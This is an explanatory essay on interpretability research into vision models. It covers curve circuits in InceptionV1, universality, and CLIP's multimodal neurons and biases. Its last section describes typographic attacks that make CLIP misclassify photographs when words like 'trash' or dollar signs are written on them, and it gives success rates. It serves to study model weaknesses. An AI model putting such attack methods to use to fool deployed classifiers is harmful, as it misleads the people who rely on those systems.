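A person who infers an algorithm from a network's weights may see one that isn't there. To address this concern, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) built the algorithm they described in *Curve Circuits*, setting the weights of an artificial network by hand rather than copying them from InceptionV1. In their account, edge detectors combine into rudimentary lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which in turn combine into full curve detectors. The weights are always positive along the tangent of the shape. The algorithm takes about 50,000 parameters, and equivariance cuts the amount one has to understand by a factor of roughly 50.

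They then ran both networks on the same drawn curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial detectors approximate the natural ones, although they handle colour and texture less well. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, presents the study as a model case of explaining a mechanism as sciences such as biology do, by taking it apart, assigning a function to each part and, optionally, rebuilding it.

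This experiment seems the best single piece of evidence in the thread, because a network built from a badly wrong account of the algorithm would most likely have ignored curves. It shows that the described weights are enough to produce the behaviour, but InceptionV1 could still contain other mechanisms among its many small weights, perhaps for handling texture.

### Weights across several layers

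Voss and colleagues also adapted other displays from *Building Blocks*. The original grid of tiles had one image for the activations at each position in a photograph. Theirs has one image for the weights at each position in the patch of input a detector reads. For a car channel, the grid shows car windows above wheels. They also applied matrix factorization to the weights. One example is a set of six high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail on one side meets smooth texture on the other. Their inputs fall largely into two groups, one for fine detail and one for smooth areas, arranged differently across the detectors.

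Factorization can be useful even without pictures of the features. It can compress the input channels to three, which can then be shown as red, green and blue. Voss and colleagues used this method to find that weights in the last layers of some networks form horizontal bands. The bands appear in networks that, like InceptionV1, end by averaging over all positions.

Often the interesting connection is between layers that aren't adjacent, so the article defines *expanded weights*, the product of the weights of successive layers. In practice they are computed by taking a gradient through the network, with every non-linear step either ignored or replaced by the nearest linear one. For example, channel 208 of mixed3b takes input from several detectors in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour, which isn't very informative. The expanded weights from two layers back show that these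 detectors jointly respond to the absence of colour in the centre.

They can also hide a connection. Channel 345 of mixed3b detects boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas, in either direction. Suppose one input is max(0, h), which responds to fine detail on the left, and another is max(0, −h), which responds to its absence there, both with weight 1. Without the cut-offs, the sum is h − h = 0, and fine detail on the left appears to have no effect. With them, the sum is the size of h, so the effect is strong whether fine detail is present or absent on the left. Voss and colleagues suggest looking at the gradient for particular photographs instead, but the results then depend on the photograph, which studying weights was supposed to avoid.

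The articles generally draw the largest weights. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small ones matter, but they suspect they could matter a good deal because of polysemantic neurons.

### Were the examples typical?

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) raises this objection about the car diagram in *Zoom In*, which builds a car detector from three grids, for windows, wheels and car bodies. The diagram doesn't show what justifies choosing those three, or how much of the original channel's behaviour would survive if only they were kept. The 2022 paper automates the choice by removing connections while measuring how well the feature is preserved. It presents this method as a way to automate and validate circuits of this kind, so the objection is more to the missing measurement than to the idea. The artificial network supplies part of what is missing for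 the curve detectors, but *Zoom In* has only the diagram for the car.

Olah and colleagues had not been looking for high-low frequency detectors, and this family confused them at first, whereas anyone might have guessed that a vision network would contain curve detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) makes the same contrast and adds that biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. The discovery of high-low frequency detectors is a fair reply to the charge that the group found only what it expected, but a weaker reply to the charge that it published the families that came out well.

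OpenAI Microscope, released in April 2020, makes the features easier to check. OpenAI describes it as a collection of visualizations for every significant layer and neuron of eight vision networks, which it calls "model organisms". InfoQ (2020) reports that for each unit, a reader can see optimized images, the dataset images that activate it strongly and plots of its responses to families of synthetic images. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* had offered only optimized images, for one network. Microscope did not yet include weights when *Curve Detectors* appeared that June, so a sceptical reader could check many features but not the circuits.

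*Zoom In* also proposes judging such work by the standard of natural science, where a claim about a network must be one that an experiment could show to be false. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. Some researchers instead want benchmarks for interpretability methods, and others want studies with users, like those the Tübingen group was about to publish.

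In its most ambitious example, Zoom In describes separate pathways in the middle of InceptionV1 for dog heads facing left and facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers and then feed the same detectors, which respond to a head in either pose. The essay does not test this example by editing the weights, but leaves that to a future article.

Olah and colleagues answer critics who find the work too qualitative by noting that the discovery of cells was also qualitative. That is true, but the same literature included Schwann's mistaken claim that cells form like crystals.

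### Ten neurons in several months

The group expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. InceptionV1's first five layers alone contain 1,056 channels, but Cammarata and colleagues argue that not every family needs a full investigation. In their experience, they can usually grasp a family's main function at a glance from optimized images and photographs, as they did with the curves.

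Experiments with people give some reason for doubt, since participants who looked at such pictures for a few seconds were poor at predicting responses to less extreme photographs. But Cammarata had years of practice, and months of later work confirmed the first glance. Most of the other families have not been confirmed in this way.

The later layers pose a harder problem. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) attributes the original circuits' limited use in later layers to polysemantic neurons. Its circuits instead link directions learned by sparse autoencoders.

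### Do the same circuits recur?

As evidence for universality, Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four quite different networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They had also seen some of the same low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Earlier research had found strongly correlated neurons in different networks, but correlated neurons can detect different features. For example, a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same photographs. To establish universality, one would have to characterize the features in several models and show that the same weights connect them, which Olah and colleagues said they hadn't done.

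Others have since done parts of it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a detector for the upper half of a curve in a vision transformer, which has a very different design from InceptionV1. Line detectors combine into a simple curve detector, which combines with more line detectors into a more complex one, much as in *Curve Circuits*. This is only one circuit, but it meets the stricter requirement because its connections match as well as its features.

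*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, 2026) breaks down the object similarities represented in 162 vision models into a small set of dimensions. The dimensions that reappear across models are easier to interpret than the model-specific ones. This fits Zoom In's claim that similar features and circuits form across models, although shared dimensions of similarity don't show whether the models' weights are similar.

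How much should recur across networks depends on how strictly one reads "analogous". In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish a strong version, in which similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from a weak one, in which they share principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. They trained small networks on group operations, which are rules for combining elements, such as adding hours on a clock. The networks consistently learned the same kind of algorithm, but the mathematical components they used for it varied considerably. For clock arithmetic, this is like always using waves but choosing different frequencies.

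*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reviews the evidence across the field and finds support only for the weak version. The hope in *Zoom In* of a "periodic table of visual features" needs something close to the strong version. That still looks possible for early vision, but there is little evidence either way for later layers.

### From pictures to words

Olah left OpenAI around the start of 2021 and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, while Goh and Cammarata stayed. In December 2021, Olah and a largely new group of colleagues started the Transformer Circuits thread with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They published it on their own website, as the Distill editors had advised authors to do five months earlier.

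The subject was now language models, which read text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Their *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The framework article multiplies out the weights of very small models, much as expanded weights do for InceptionV1. In the simplest of these models, the product relates tokens to tokens, so one can read a head's behaviour from a table of words without optimizing an image to name the units.

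*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2022) applied the claim about universality, along with the method, to language models. It studied attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "Dalloway" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, such a head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues analysed the weights that determine where these heads attend and what they copy. This extended the claim from the heads' behaviour to their circuits, as the Distill thread had tried to do for curves.

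They call the comparison with vision only "kind of analogous", since a head that attends in the same way in two models is not quite the same as a shared feature. Single neurons in language models recur much less often. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) summarizes a result by Gurnee and colleagues that only 1% to 5% of neurons were *universal* across GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. The review adds that polysemantic neurons may have hidden features the models share, and that researchers using sparse autoencoders have since found much more similar features across language models of different designs and sizes.

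## Multimodal Neurons, 2021

In 2005, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues published *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, a study of single cells in eight people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted to find where their seizures began. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry". Goh and colleagues open their essay of 4 March 2021 with this research because they had found units in CLIP that behave similarly, which they call *multimodal neurons*. Goh and Michael Petrov found the first one among dataset examples. It responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and images of the word "spider".

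For contrast, the essay shows unit 483 of InceptionV1, a person detector. It responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

### Where the comparison with human cells holds

CLIP's multimodal neurons and human concept cells both respond to one subject across very different images, and also to related subjects. CLIP has no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but it has one for the television series "Friends" that responds to her. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a human cell that responds to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren. Both men appeared in *Rocky* films, but the cell doesn't respond to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky.

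The Halle Berry cell was unusual even among the cells recorded in 2005, though. Quian Quiroga and his co-authors recorded 993 units, each a single cell or several neighbouring cells whose signals they couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object, and only 8 responded to both a person and that person's written name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* gives a higher share, 86 of 314 selective units, though it defines "selective" differently. Goh and colleagues don't report how many of CLIP's units respond to photographs, drawings and words alike, so we can't compare CLIP's proportion with those in the brain.

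"Multimodal" also has a narrower meaning for CLIP's units than for human cells. Goh and his co-authors study only the half of CLIP that processes images, so their units receive written words only as images. Human cells can respond to sound and smell as well. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a 2009 report of a cell that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written name and to a computer pronouncing it. According to *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, one cell responded to a picture of a banana, the word "banana" and the smell. Goh and colleagues suggest that the match between CLIP's image half and its text half might be the equivalent of hearing a name, but they find it less interesting because CLIP is trained directly to produce that match.

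Another difference is that a CLIP unit's response depends only on the image, since the weights don't change after training. Human cells also respond to what the person is doing. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) reports on 61 such cells in twelve patients. Thirty-three of them responded to a picture of something else when the patient had to compare it with the cell's preferred subject, but not otherwise. The cells can also learn new associations quickly. Arruda and Quian Quiroga regard them as building blocks of *episodic* memory, the memory of personal events, in which links are arbitrary. For example, two people may become linked because you met them at the same party. They argue that general knowledge is stored elsewhere in the brain, in ordered hierarchies. On this account, CLIP's units seem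 closer to general knowledge, because they group things by topic and include separate units for the world, the northern hemisphere, the USA and the US West Coast.

Researchers also disagree about the human side of the comparison. Some have proposed that certain cells in this part of the brain respond to visual similarity between pictures rather than to a shared subject. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind this proposal showed each picture only once, used a lenient threshold and measured responses too late to be part of visual perception. Quian Quiroga is defending his own discovery, but visual similarity can't easily explain a response to a written name.

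Neither group claims that a single unit stands for a single person. The 2005 paper notes that its sessions lasted only about half an hour. Because the researchers found a cell for Jennifer Aniston in so short a search, that cell probably also responds to things they never showed. Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neuron" for CLIP because it invites overinterpretation. They compare their units to the topic features of language models, which respond to a whole subject area.

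### Training on 400 million captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. In each training step, the networks process N images and their N texts, and training adjusts the weights so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own text and away from the other texts. With s_ij for the cosine between image i and text j, and m for a multiplier that training also adjusts, the quantity to minimize is:

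$$L = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{m s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{m s_{ij}}} + \log \frac{e^{m s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{m s_{ji}}} \right]$$

The first fraction is a softmax over all the texts for one image, and the second is a softmax over all the images for one text. Suppose there are only two captions, and a photograph of a dog has a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other. The multiplier starts at about 14.3, which gives the right caption a probability of about 81%. When the multiplier reaches its upper limit of 100, the same cosines give a probability of nearly 100%. In practice N was 32,768, so each training step compared more than a billion pairings, of which 32,768 were correct.

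This is called a *contrastive* objective. Radford and colleagues had first trained a model to write the captions, but it learned to recognize ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a model that only predicted which words a caption contains. Replacing that prediction with matching made learning another four times more efficient. CLIP can classify images without further training. A user writes a text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text whose vector is closest to the image's. It matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

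A model is better at finding the right caption among thousands if it can recognize anything the caption's writer might mention, including celebrities, places and moods. Training on ImageNet's labels did little to reward InceptionV1 for learning these. Captions probably also repeat words visible in the image, which would reward learning to read. Goh and colleagues add that language models tend to learn topics. For the two halves to match, either the text half must give these up or the image half must develop its own versions of them. They also examined an earlier model trained to predict the text word by word, and its features seemed similar. This suggests that the captions matter more than the contrastive objective, although the similarity is only an impression from looking at both models.

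"Multimodal Neurons" focuses on RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image network takes about four times the computation of ResNet-50. The last convolutional layer has 2,560 channels, which the essay calls neurons. Feature visualization worked poorly on the largest CLIP models, for reasons that remained unclear.

### Sorting a layer by hand

For each neuron, the team looked at optimized images, the dataset examples that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images. They found neurons for holidays, religions, brands, art styles, colours and fictional universes, and some that count duplicates. A few respond to spelling. One of these responds to words ending in "-ing", and its activation seems to depend on how many letters must change to produce "-ing".

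To estimate how many neurons make sense, they checked a sample of 50:

| Judgement | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Interpretable | 76% |
| Responds to unrelated things, but each is interpretable | 18% |
| Not yet interpretable | 6% |

The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 64% to 88%. The team made the judgements itself, and the essay doesn't report whether other people would have agreed given the same material. Readers can at least check the examples, because OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 and added pages for every one of its neurons to Microscope.

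For three neurons the team did something closer to an experiment.

### The Trump neuron

CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most public figures and represents them with combinations of neurons. Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and the researchers suspect that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

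The Trump neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Trump, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. To study weaker responses, the team used the method of *Curve Detectors* and labelled about 650 images from across the activation range by hand. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump.

This shows that a very strong response almost always means Trump, but not that every image of Trump produces one. Suppose that one image in 10,000 shows him and that half of these have activations near zero. Then only about one in 20,000 images with activations near zero would show him. A labeller who looked at 50 of them would almost certainly see none, so the chart would not reveal that the neuron misses half the images of him.

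Goh and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To address it, they searched Google Images for various people "giving a speech at a microphone", removed images that didn't show the person's face clearly, and measured the neuron's median activation for each person. Among the eleven people charted, Nelson Mandela and Martin Luther King Jr. are at the low end, and Steve Bannon, Mike Pence and Trump are at the high end. The neuron's response roughly follows how closely people associate each person with Trump. Using the same search phrase for everyone sensibly controls for the microphone and podium. But image search favours clear, typical pictures, so this test probably also underestimates how often the neuron misses Trump.

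The most negative activations came from musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. The labelled set contained only four images related to black or gay rights, so the team searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each without looking at their activations. These images had activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr., always scored −4 or lower, while a photograph of several black teenagers with raised fists scored −2.5.

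This result shows the association in the weights, but it is weaker evidence about CLIP's behaviour. Negative sums are set to zero, so later layers receive zero whether the sum was −2 or −6. A rainbow flag can still affect the neuron's output by cancelling positive evidence for Trump at the same position in the image.

### Regions and mental illness

Some neurons respond to a region of the world: its place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife, well-known people and the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map. To count these neurons, the team looked at the five words that activated each neuron most. In RN50x4, all five words were geographic for 64 neurons (2.5%). This count misses a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey", so the team estimated that about 4% of neurons are regional, or up to 8% with a looser definition.

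Every model has an Australia neuron, but some have no neuron for the UK, which seems to be part of a Europe neuron instead. RN50x4 has three neurons for parts of Africa, around 4% of its regional neurons, though the continent has about 15% of the world's people. The optimized image for one of the three contained the text "Imbewu", which the authors learned was the title of a South African television drama.

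The team labelled more than 400 images in the same way for one of the African neurons. Its strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its moderate responses, which were far more common, depended mostly on ethnicity. Anyone who looked only at the strongest images would take it for a flag detector. The essay calls it the East Africa neuron, although the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. The three names may therefore be less reliable than the finding that CLIP separates several regions of the continent.

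The "mental illness" neuron responds to words for distress, such as "depression" and "lonely", to words for treatment, such as "therapy", and to insults such as "psycho". Sad faces and images of drugs activate it more weakly. Blind labelling confirmed that the strongest responses were all to images related to negative mental states, while images of sport, travel and pets often gave negative sums. The neuron's response doesn't show how anyone in a photograph feels, and the authors warn that facial expressions don't reliably show emotion.

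### One facet at a time

A single optimized image represents such neurons poorly. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to the word "joy", but the image may show only one of these or an unreadable mixture. The diversity term of 2017 makes several images differ from one another but doesn't let the researcher choose what each one shows. Goh developed *faceted feature visualization* to allow this choice.

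The researcher first collects images on a theme, such as faces, written text or architecture, and trains a linear classifier to tell them from ordinary photographs using the activations of an earlier layer. The classifier's weights w are positive for channels typical of the theme. If g(x) gives the earlier layer's activations for an image x, and f computes the neuron's activation from them, the program maximizes:

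$$f(g(x)) + w^T \big( g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x)) \big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The expression in the large brackets is activation times gradient, the attribution formula from *Building Blocks*, so it estimates how much each earlier channel contributes to the neuron. The second term therefore favors images that activate the neuron through channels that belong to the theme.

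One could also simply add wᵀg(x), which rewards every channel typical of the theme. An invented happiness neuron shows the difference. It depends equally on a channel for smiling mouths and a channel for letters, with a gradient of 0.5 for each, and not at all on a channel for hair. For the face theme, the classifier's weights are 1 for mouths, 1 for hair and −1 for letters. Each image below activates one channel with a strength of 4:

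| Image shows | Neuron alone | With wᵀg(x) | Faceted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling mouth | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Letters | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Hair | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The simpler objective rewards hair, which has nothing to do with the neuron. The faceted objective gives hair no weight, because the neuron's gradient with respect to it is zero. Goh and colleagues found their version gave much better images in practice and suspect this filtering is why.

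The method is narrower than ordinary feature visualization. It shows which face would activate the neuron, even if the neuron seldom responds to faces, so the researcher still needs photographs to find out how much each facet matters.

### Adding neurons up

To see how CLIP uses these neurons, Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier for ImageNet on the last layer's activations and forced most of its weights to zero. This left an average of three neurons per class, or about 3,000 of more than 2.5 million weights. The right class was still among the classifier's top five guesses 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

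The weights are few enough to read. A bird neuron counts towards "bald eagle", "magpie" and "albatross", a string-instrument neuron towards "violin" and "banjo", and an underwater neuron towards various classes connected with water. ImageNet's designers took its classes from such a hierarchy, but CLIP's training didn't include it. Goh and colleagues suggest that such a hierarchy may form in every learning system. That seems premature. CLIP could have learned it from the captions, since people who write about eagles and magpies also write about birds. The low accuracy also means that CLIP carries much information that the three neurons leave out.

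A text can take the place of the trained classifier. If one ignores where things are in the image, CLIP's score for an image and a text is approximately

$$\text{logit} \approx \frac{x_{\text{img}}^T \, W \, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}} \rVert \, \lVert x_{\text{text}} \rVert}$$

Here x_img holds the activations of the last convolutional layer, x_text is the vector for the text, and W is a fixed matrix. For a given text, Wx_text is a list with one weight for each image neuron. The team computed these lists for sentences such as "i am feeling bored" and used a method that picks out the few neurons that best distinguish one emotion from the others. The results read like sums:

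- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- jealous = success + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

CLIP has dozens of emotion neurons, but English has far more words for emotions. Sums of these neurons would explain how CLIP can recognize feelings that have no neuron of their own. When the team arranged all the emotion words by two underlying factors, the factors roughly matched pleasantness and intensity, the two axes psychologists often use.

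The team chose the labels on the right-hand side and removed some neurons from the sums by hand. They call the formula a somewhat extreme simplification. To check it, they took the top neuron in each sum shown in the essay, artificially raised its activation while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word increased. That is good evidence for the first term of each sum, but the check didn't cover the other terms or the sum as a whole.

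OpenAI reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but its researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no sensible sum of neurons, such as "California" plus "city". They believe CLIP holds the information in some other form.

### Bias

Some of the associations are offensive. One neuron responds to images of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that this wasn't an accident of one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared whole activation vectors. They first subtracted the average over 10,000 English words, because all the images share black text on a white background, which would otherwise dominate the comparison. The cosine between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was then 0.52, the highest for any word that doesn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine of about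 0.98, which is nearly meaningless.

An immigration neuron responds to Latin America. OpenAI also describes a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, and compares this to earlier photo-tagging incidents it considers unacceptable.

A neuron of this kind doesn't prove that CLIP's decisions are biased. The essay's example is a neuron for hate speech and sexual content, which could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. The emotion sums are stronger evidence because they show how CLIP uses the neurons. The sum for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, and the sum for "confident" includes one for being overweight. If these weights are right, Asian cultural symbols in a photograph would by themselves make it a better match for "I feel pressured". Goh and colleagues call the neurons a warning sign for bias, including kinds that people aren't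 looking for, such as bias against parents when a child's drawing hangs in the background. They don't measure how often these associations change a caption or a classification.

### Later searches for multimodal neurons

CLIP learned from images and text together, so neurons that connect the two aren't entirely surprising. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues looked for them in a system whose parts had learned separately. A single linear layer connected an image network trained without text to GPT-J, a language model trained without images. Only the linear layer had learned from images with captions.

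The translation from images into words seems to happen inside GPT-J rather than in the linear layer. When the researchers converted the linear layer's output for 1,000 images into the nearest words, those words described the images no better than words from random vectors did. To find the neurons responsible for the translation, they again used activation times gradient, this time for the first noun in the caption, and then computed which words each neuron makes more likely. Neuron 2019 in layer 14, for example, responds to horses in images and raises the probability of words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

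They then removed the 6,400 neurons with the highest scores, which lowered the probability of the caption's noun by 80% on average. Removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. The 2021 essay mostly lacks this kind of causal test. But because they removed so many neurons at once, the experiment is better evidence about the group than about the horse neuron. The study covers one system, and its neurons are multimodal in a different sense from CLIP's. They turn an image into a word, whereas CLIP's respond both to pictures of a thing and to pictures of its written name.

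Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, also studied CLIP, but in a version whose image encoder is a vision transformer. They argue that switching off a neuron and measuring the total change in the output, its *indirect effect*, is misleading because other neurons encode the same concept and compensate. They instead measured the part of a neuron's effect that passes through later attention heads straight to the output, which they call the *second-order effect*. Replacing the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, while doing the same with the indirect effects lowered it only to 52.3%.

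Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in CLIP's shared image-text space described that effect well. Gandelsman and colleagues could therefore describe each neuron with a short list of texts. Most of the lists mix several subjects. For example, one includes limousines, pinstriped suits, yachts and convertibles. They conclude that CLIP's neurons respond to multiple, often unrelated, concepts.

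This result and the 76% in the 2021 essay can both be right, because the two studies looked at different networks and layers, and Goh and his co-authors judged what activates a neuron, while Gandelsman and colleagues judged what it contributes to the output. Deciding what counts as unrelated is also partly subjective. For example, another neuron's list includes "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which a generous reader could sum up as winter.

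To test their descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues used a language model and an image generator to make pictures of one object that include things CLIP's neurons associate with another. The pictures fooled CLIP 22.7% of the time for dogs and deer, and 5% to 8% of the time for four other pairs. Pictures based on random neurons fooled it about 1% of the time or less. The success rates are modest, but they show that the descriptions contain real information about CLIP's mistakes.

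Since 2025, researchers have moved the search to other layers, models and units. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) finds neurons in CLIP that respond to both a colour and its written name, in earlier layers than the one Goh and colleagues studied. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts these models' neurons into visual, textual and multimodal types. The multimodal neurons usually respond to matching concepts in images and text, although this finding relies on people looking at many examples, as in 2021.

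Other researchers study the directions that sparse autoencoders learn instead of individual neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores units by how consistent the images that activate them are, and reports that larger autoencoders find more units with a single meaning. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses models to decide which units are multimodal. One model writes a description from the images that activate a unit and another description from the texts. The unit counts as multimodal only if the two descriptions have a cosine similarity above 0.8 in both CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model from Google. This avoids relying on the researchers' visual judgement, but the models used may share the associations under study.

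*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) extends the search for multimodal neurons to sound. It criticizes another study of speech models for measuring only how much the neurons for speech and text overlap, without testing whether the model relies on them. The same criticism would apply to most of the neurons in the 2021 essay, since Goh and his co-authors intervened on only a few of them.

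## Typographic attacks on CLIP

When a neuron responds both to a thing and to its written name, the layers after it receive the same signal for either. In OpenAI's example, the finance neuron (unit 1330 of RN50x4) responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs. OpenAI made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by writing dollar signs over a photograph of the dog.

A hypothetical classifier illustrates how a typographic attack can happen. Its score for "poodle" is three times the activation of a dog neuron, and its score for "piggy bank" is twice the activation of the finance neuron.

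| Image | Dog neuron | Finance neuron | "Poodle" score | "Piggy bank" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Poodle covered in dollar signs | 3 | 8 | 9 | 16 |

The dog neuron responds almost as strongly as before. But the classifier learned its weight for the finance neuron from photographs of piggy banks, and an activation of 8 affects its output the same way whether coins or letters caused it.

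Training probably encourages CLIP to identify objects by the text on them. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) point out in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* that text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names.

The idea for the attack came as much from CLIP's behaviour as from its neurons. According to the contributor notes in "Multimodal Neurons", Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images, he proposed attacking it with words, and Chelsea Voss tested whether this worked. The team put wrong handwritten labels on everyday objects, such as a note reading "iPod" on an apple, and the labels often changed the classification.

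### Eight copies of a word on 1,000 photographs

To measure how often such attacks succeed, the team automated them. A program wrote the attack text on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, always in the same font and at the same eight arbitrarily chosen positions. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations then labelled the altered photographs. Without added text, it labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack succeeded only if it changed the top label to the target class.

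| Text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The essay's text also reports a 97% success rate for the most successful attacks, with around 7% of pixels changed, but doesn't name the classifier. This figure doesn't match the result for "trash". It may be for the *zero-shot* classifier, in which CLIP itself matches images to class descriptions, and which Voss also attacked. For the linear classifier, 95.4% is the safer figure to quote.

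The text can't have caused these errors simply by covering the objects, because hiding different objects wouldn't make the classifier label nearly all of them as waste containers. The lower success rates may even understate the effect of the text. For example, "meow" is presumably evidence for every breed of cat, but only "Siamese cat" counted as a success.

Goh and colleagues call the results competitive with the adversarial patch, a sticker that a program optimizes to make a model output a chosen label. The patch was tested on a different model, however. The typographic attack works only on models that can read, but it needs no program or access to the network.

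*Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) tried variations on the attack and described CLIP's habit as "read first, look later". A small "bike" label on a photograph of a Model T Ford only lowered CLIP's confidence, while larger labels such as "oxcart" changed its answer. CLIP classified an apple labelled "beetle" as a "bee", perhaps because it connects the two insects or because "beetle" begins with "bee". The paper tried each variation on only one or a few pictures, so the results are more useful as ideas for further tests than as measurements.

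### What the neurons contributed

The basic attack required no knowledge of neurons, only the observation that CLIP could read text in images. Radford based the proposal on CLIP's behavior, and the team found the words "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library" by searching through short ImageNet class names.

The team found the other three texts by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular kinds of writing. None of the three is a class name, so the search through the names would have missed them. A neuron for waste containers, for example, also responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage". The team used what a neuron responds to to predict what the classifier would do with a thousand photographs, and this led to the strongest attack in the table. But a person could have guessed "trash" and "meow" without looking at any neuron, and the essay doesn't compare the team's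 choices with such guesses. Dollar signs are harder to guess, and they gave the weakest attack.

The linear classifier is better evidence than the zero-shot one that CLIP connects written words to the things they name. A zero-shot classifier has a text vector for "pizza", so CLIP could match the letters in the picture to the letters in the class name without connecting either to a pizza. The linear classifier never receives the class names. It learned "waste container" from photographs, so the word "trash" can trigger that label only if it activates channels that those photographs also activate. Some of the photographed bins may have had "trash" written on them, which would weaken the argument. The argument is stronger for "meow" and Siamese cats, because few photographs of the cats would include the word.

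This still concerns the layer as a whole, and the finance neuron could be one of hundreds of channels through which dollar signs affect the answer. A direct test of its role would be to set it to zero, repeat the attack and compare the result with the effect of removing other neurons, but the essay does not report one. The attack therefore confirms that CLIP's last layer responds to some words much as it does to the things they name, though it is weaker evidence that the neurons the team identified are responsible.

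### Colour words

People are also affected by written words they are supposed to ignore. In the *Stroop test*, named after the psychologist who published it in 1935, a person might have to name the ink colour of the word "green" printed in red. People are slower and make more mistakes when the word doesn't match the ink colour.

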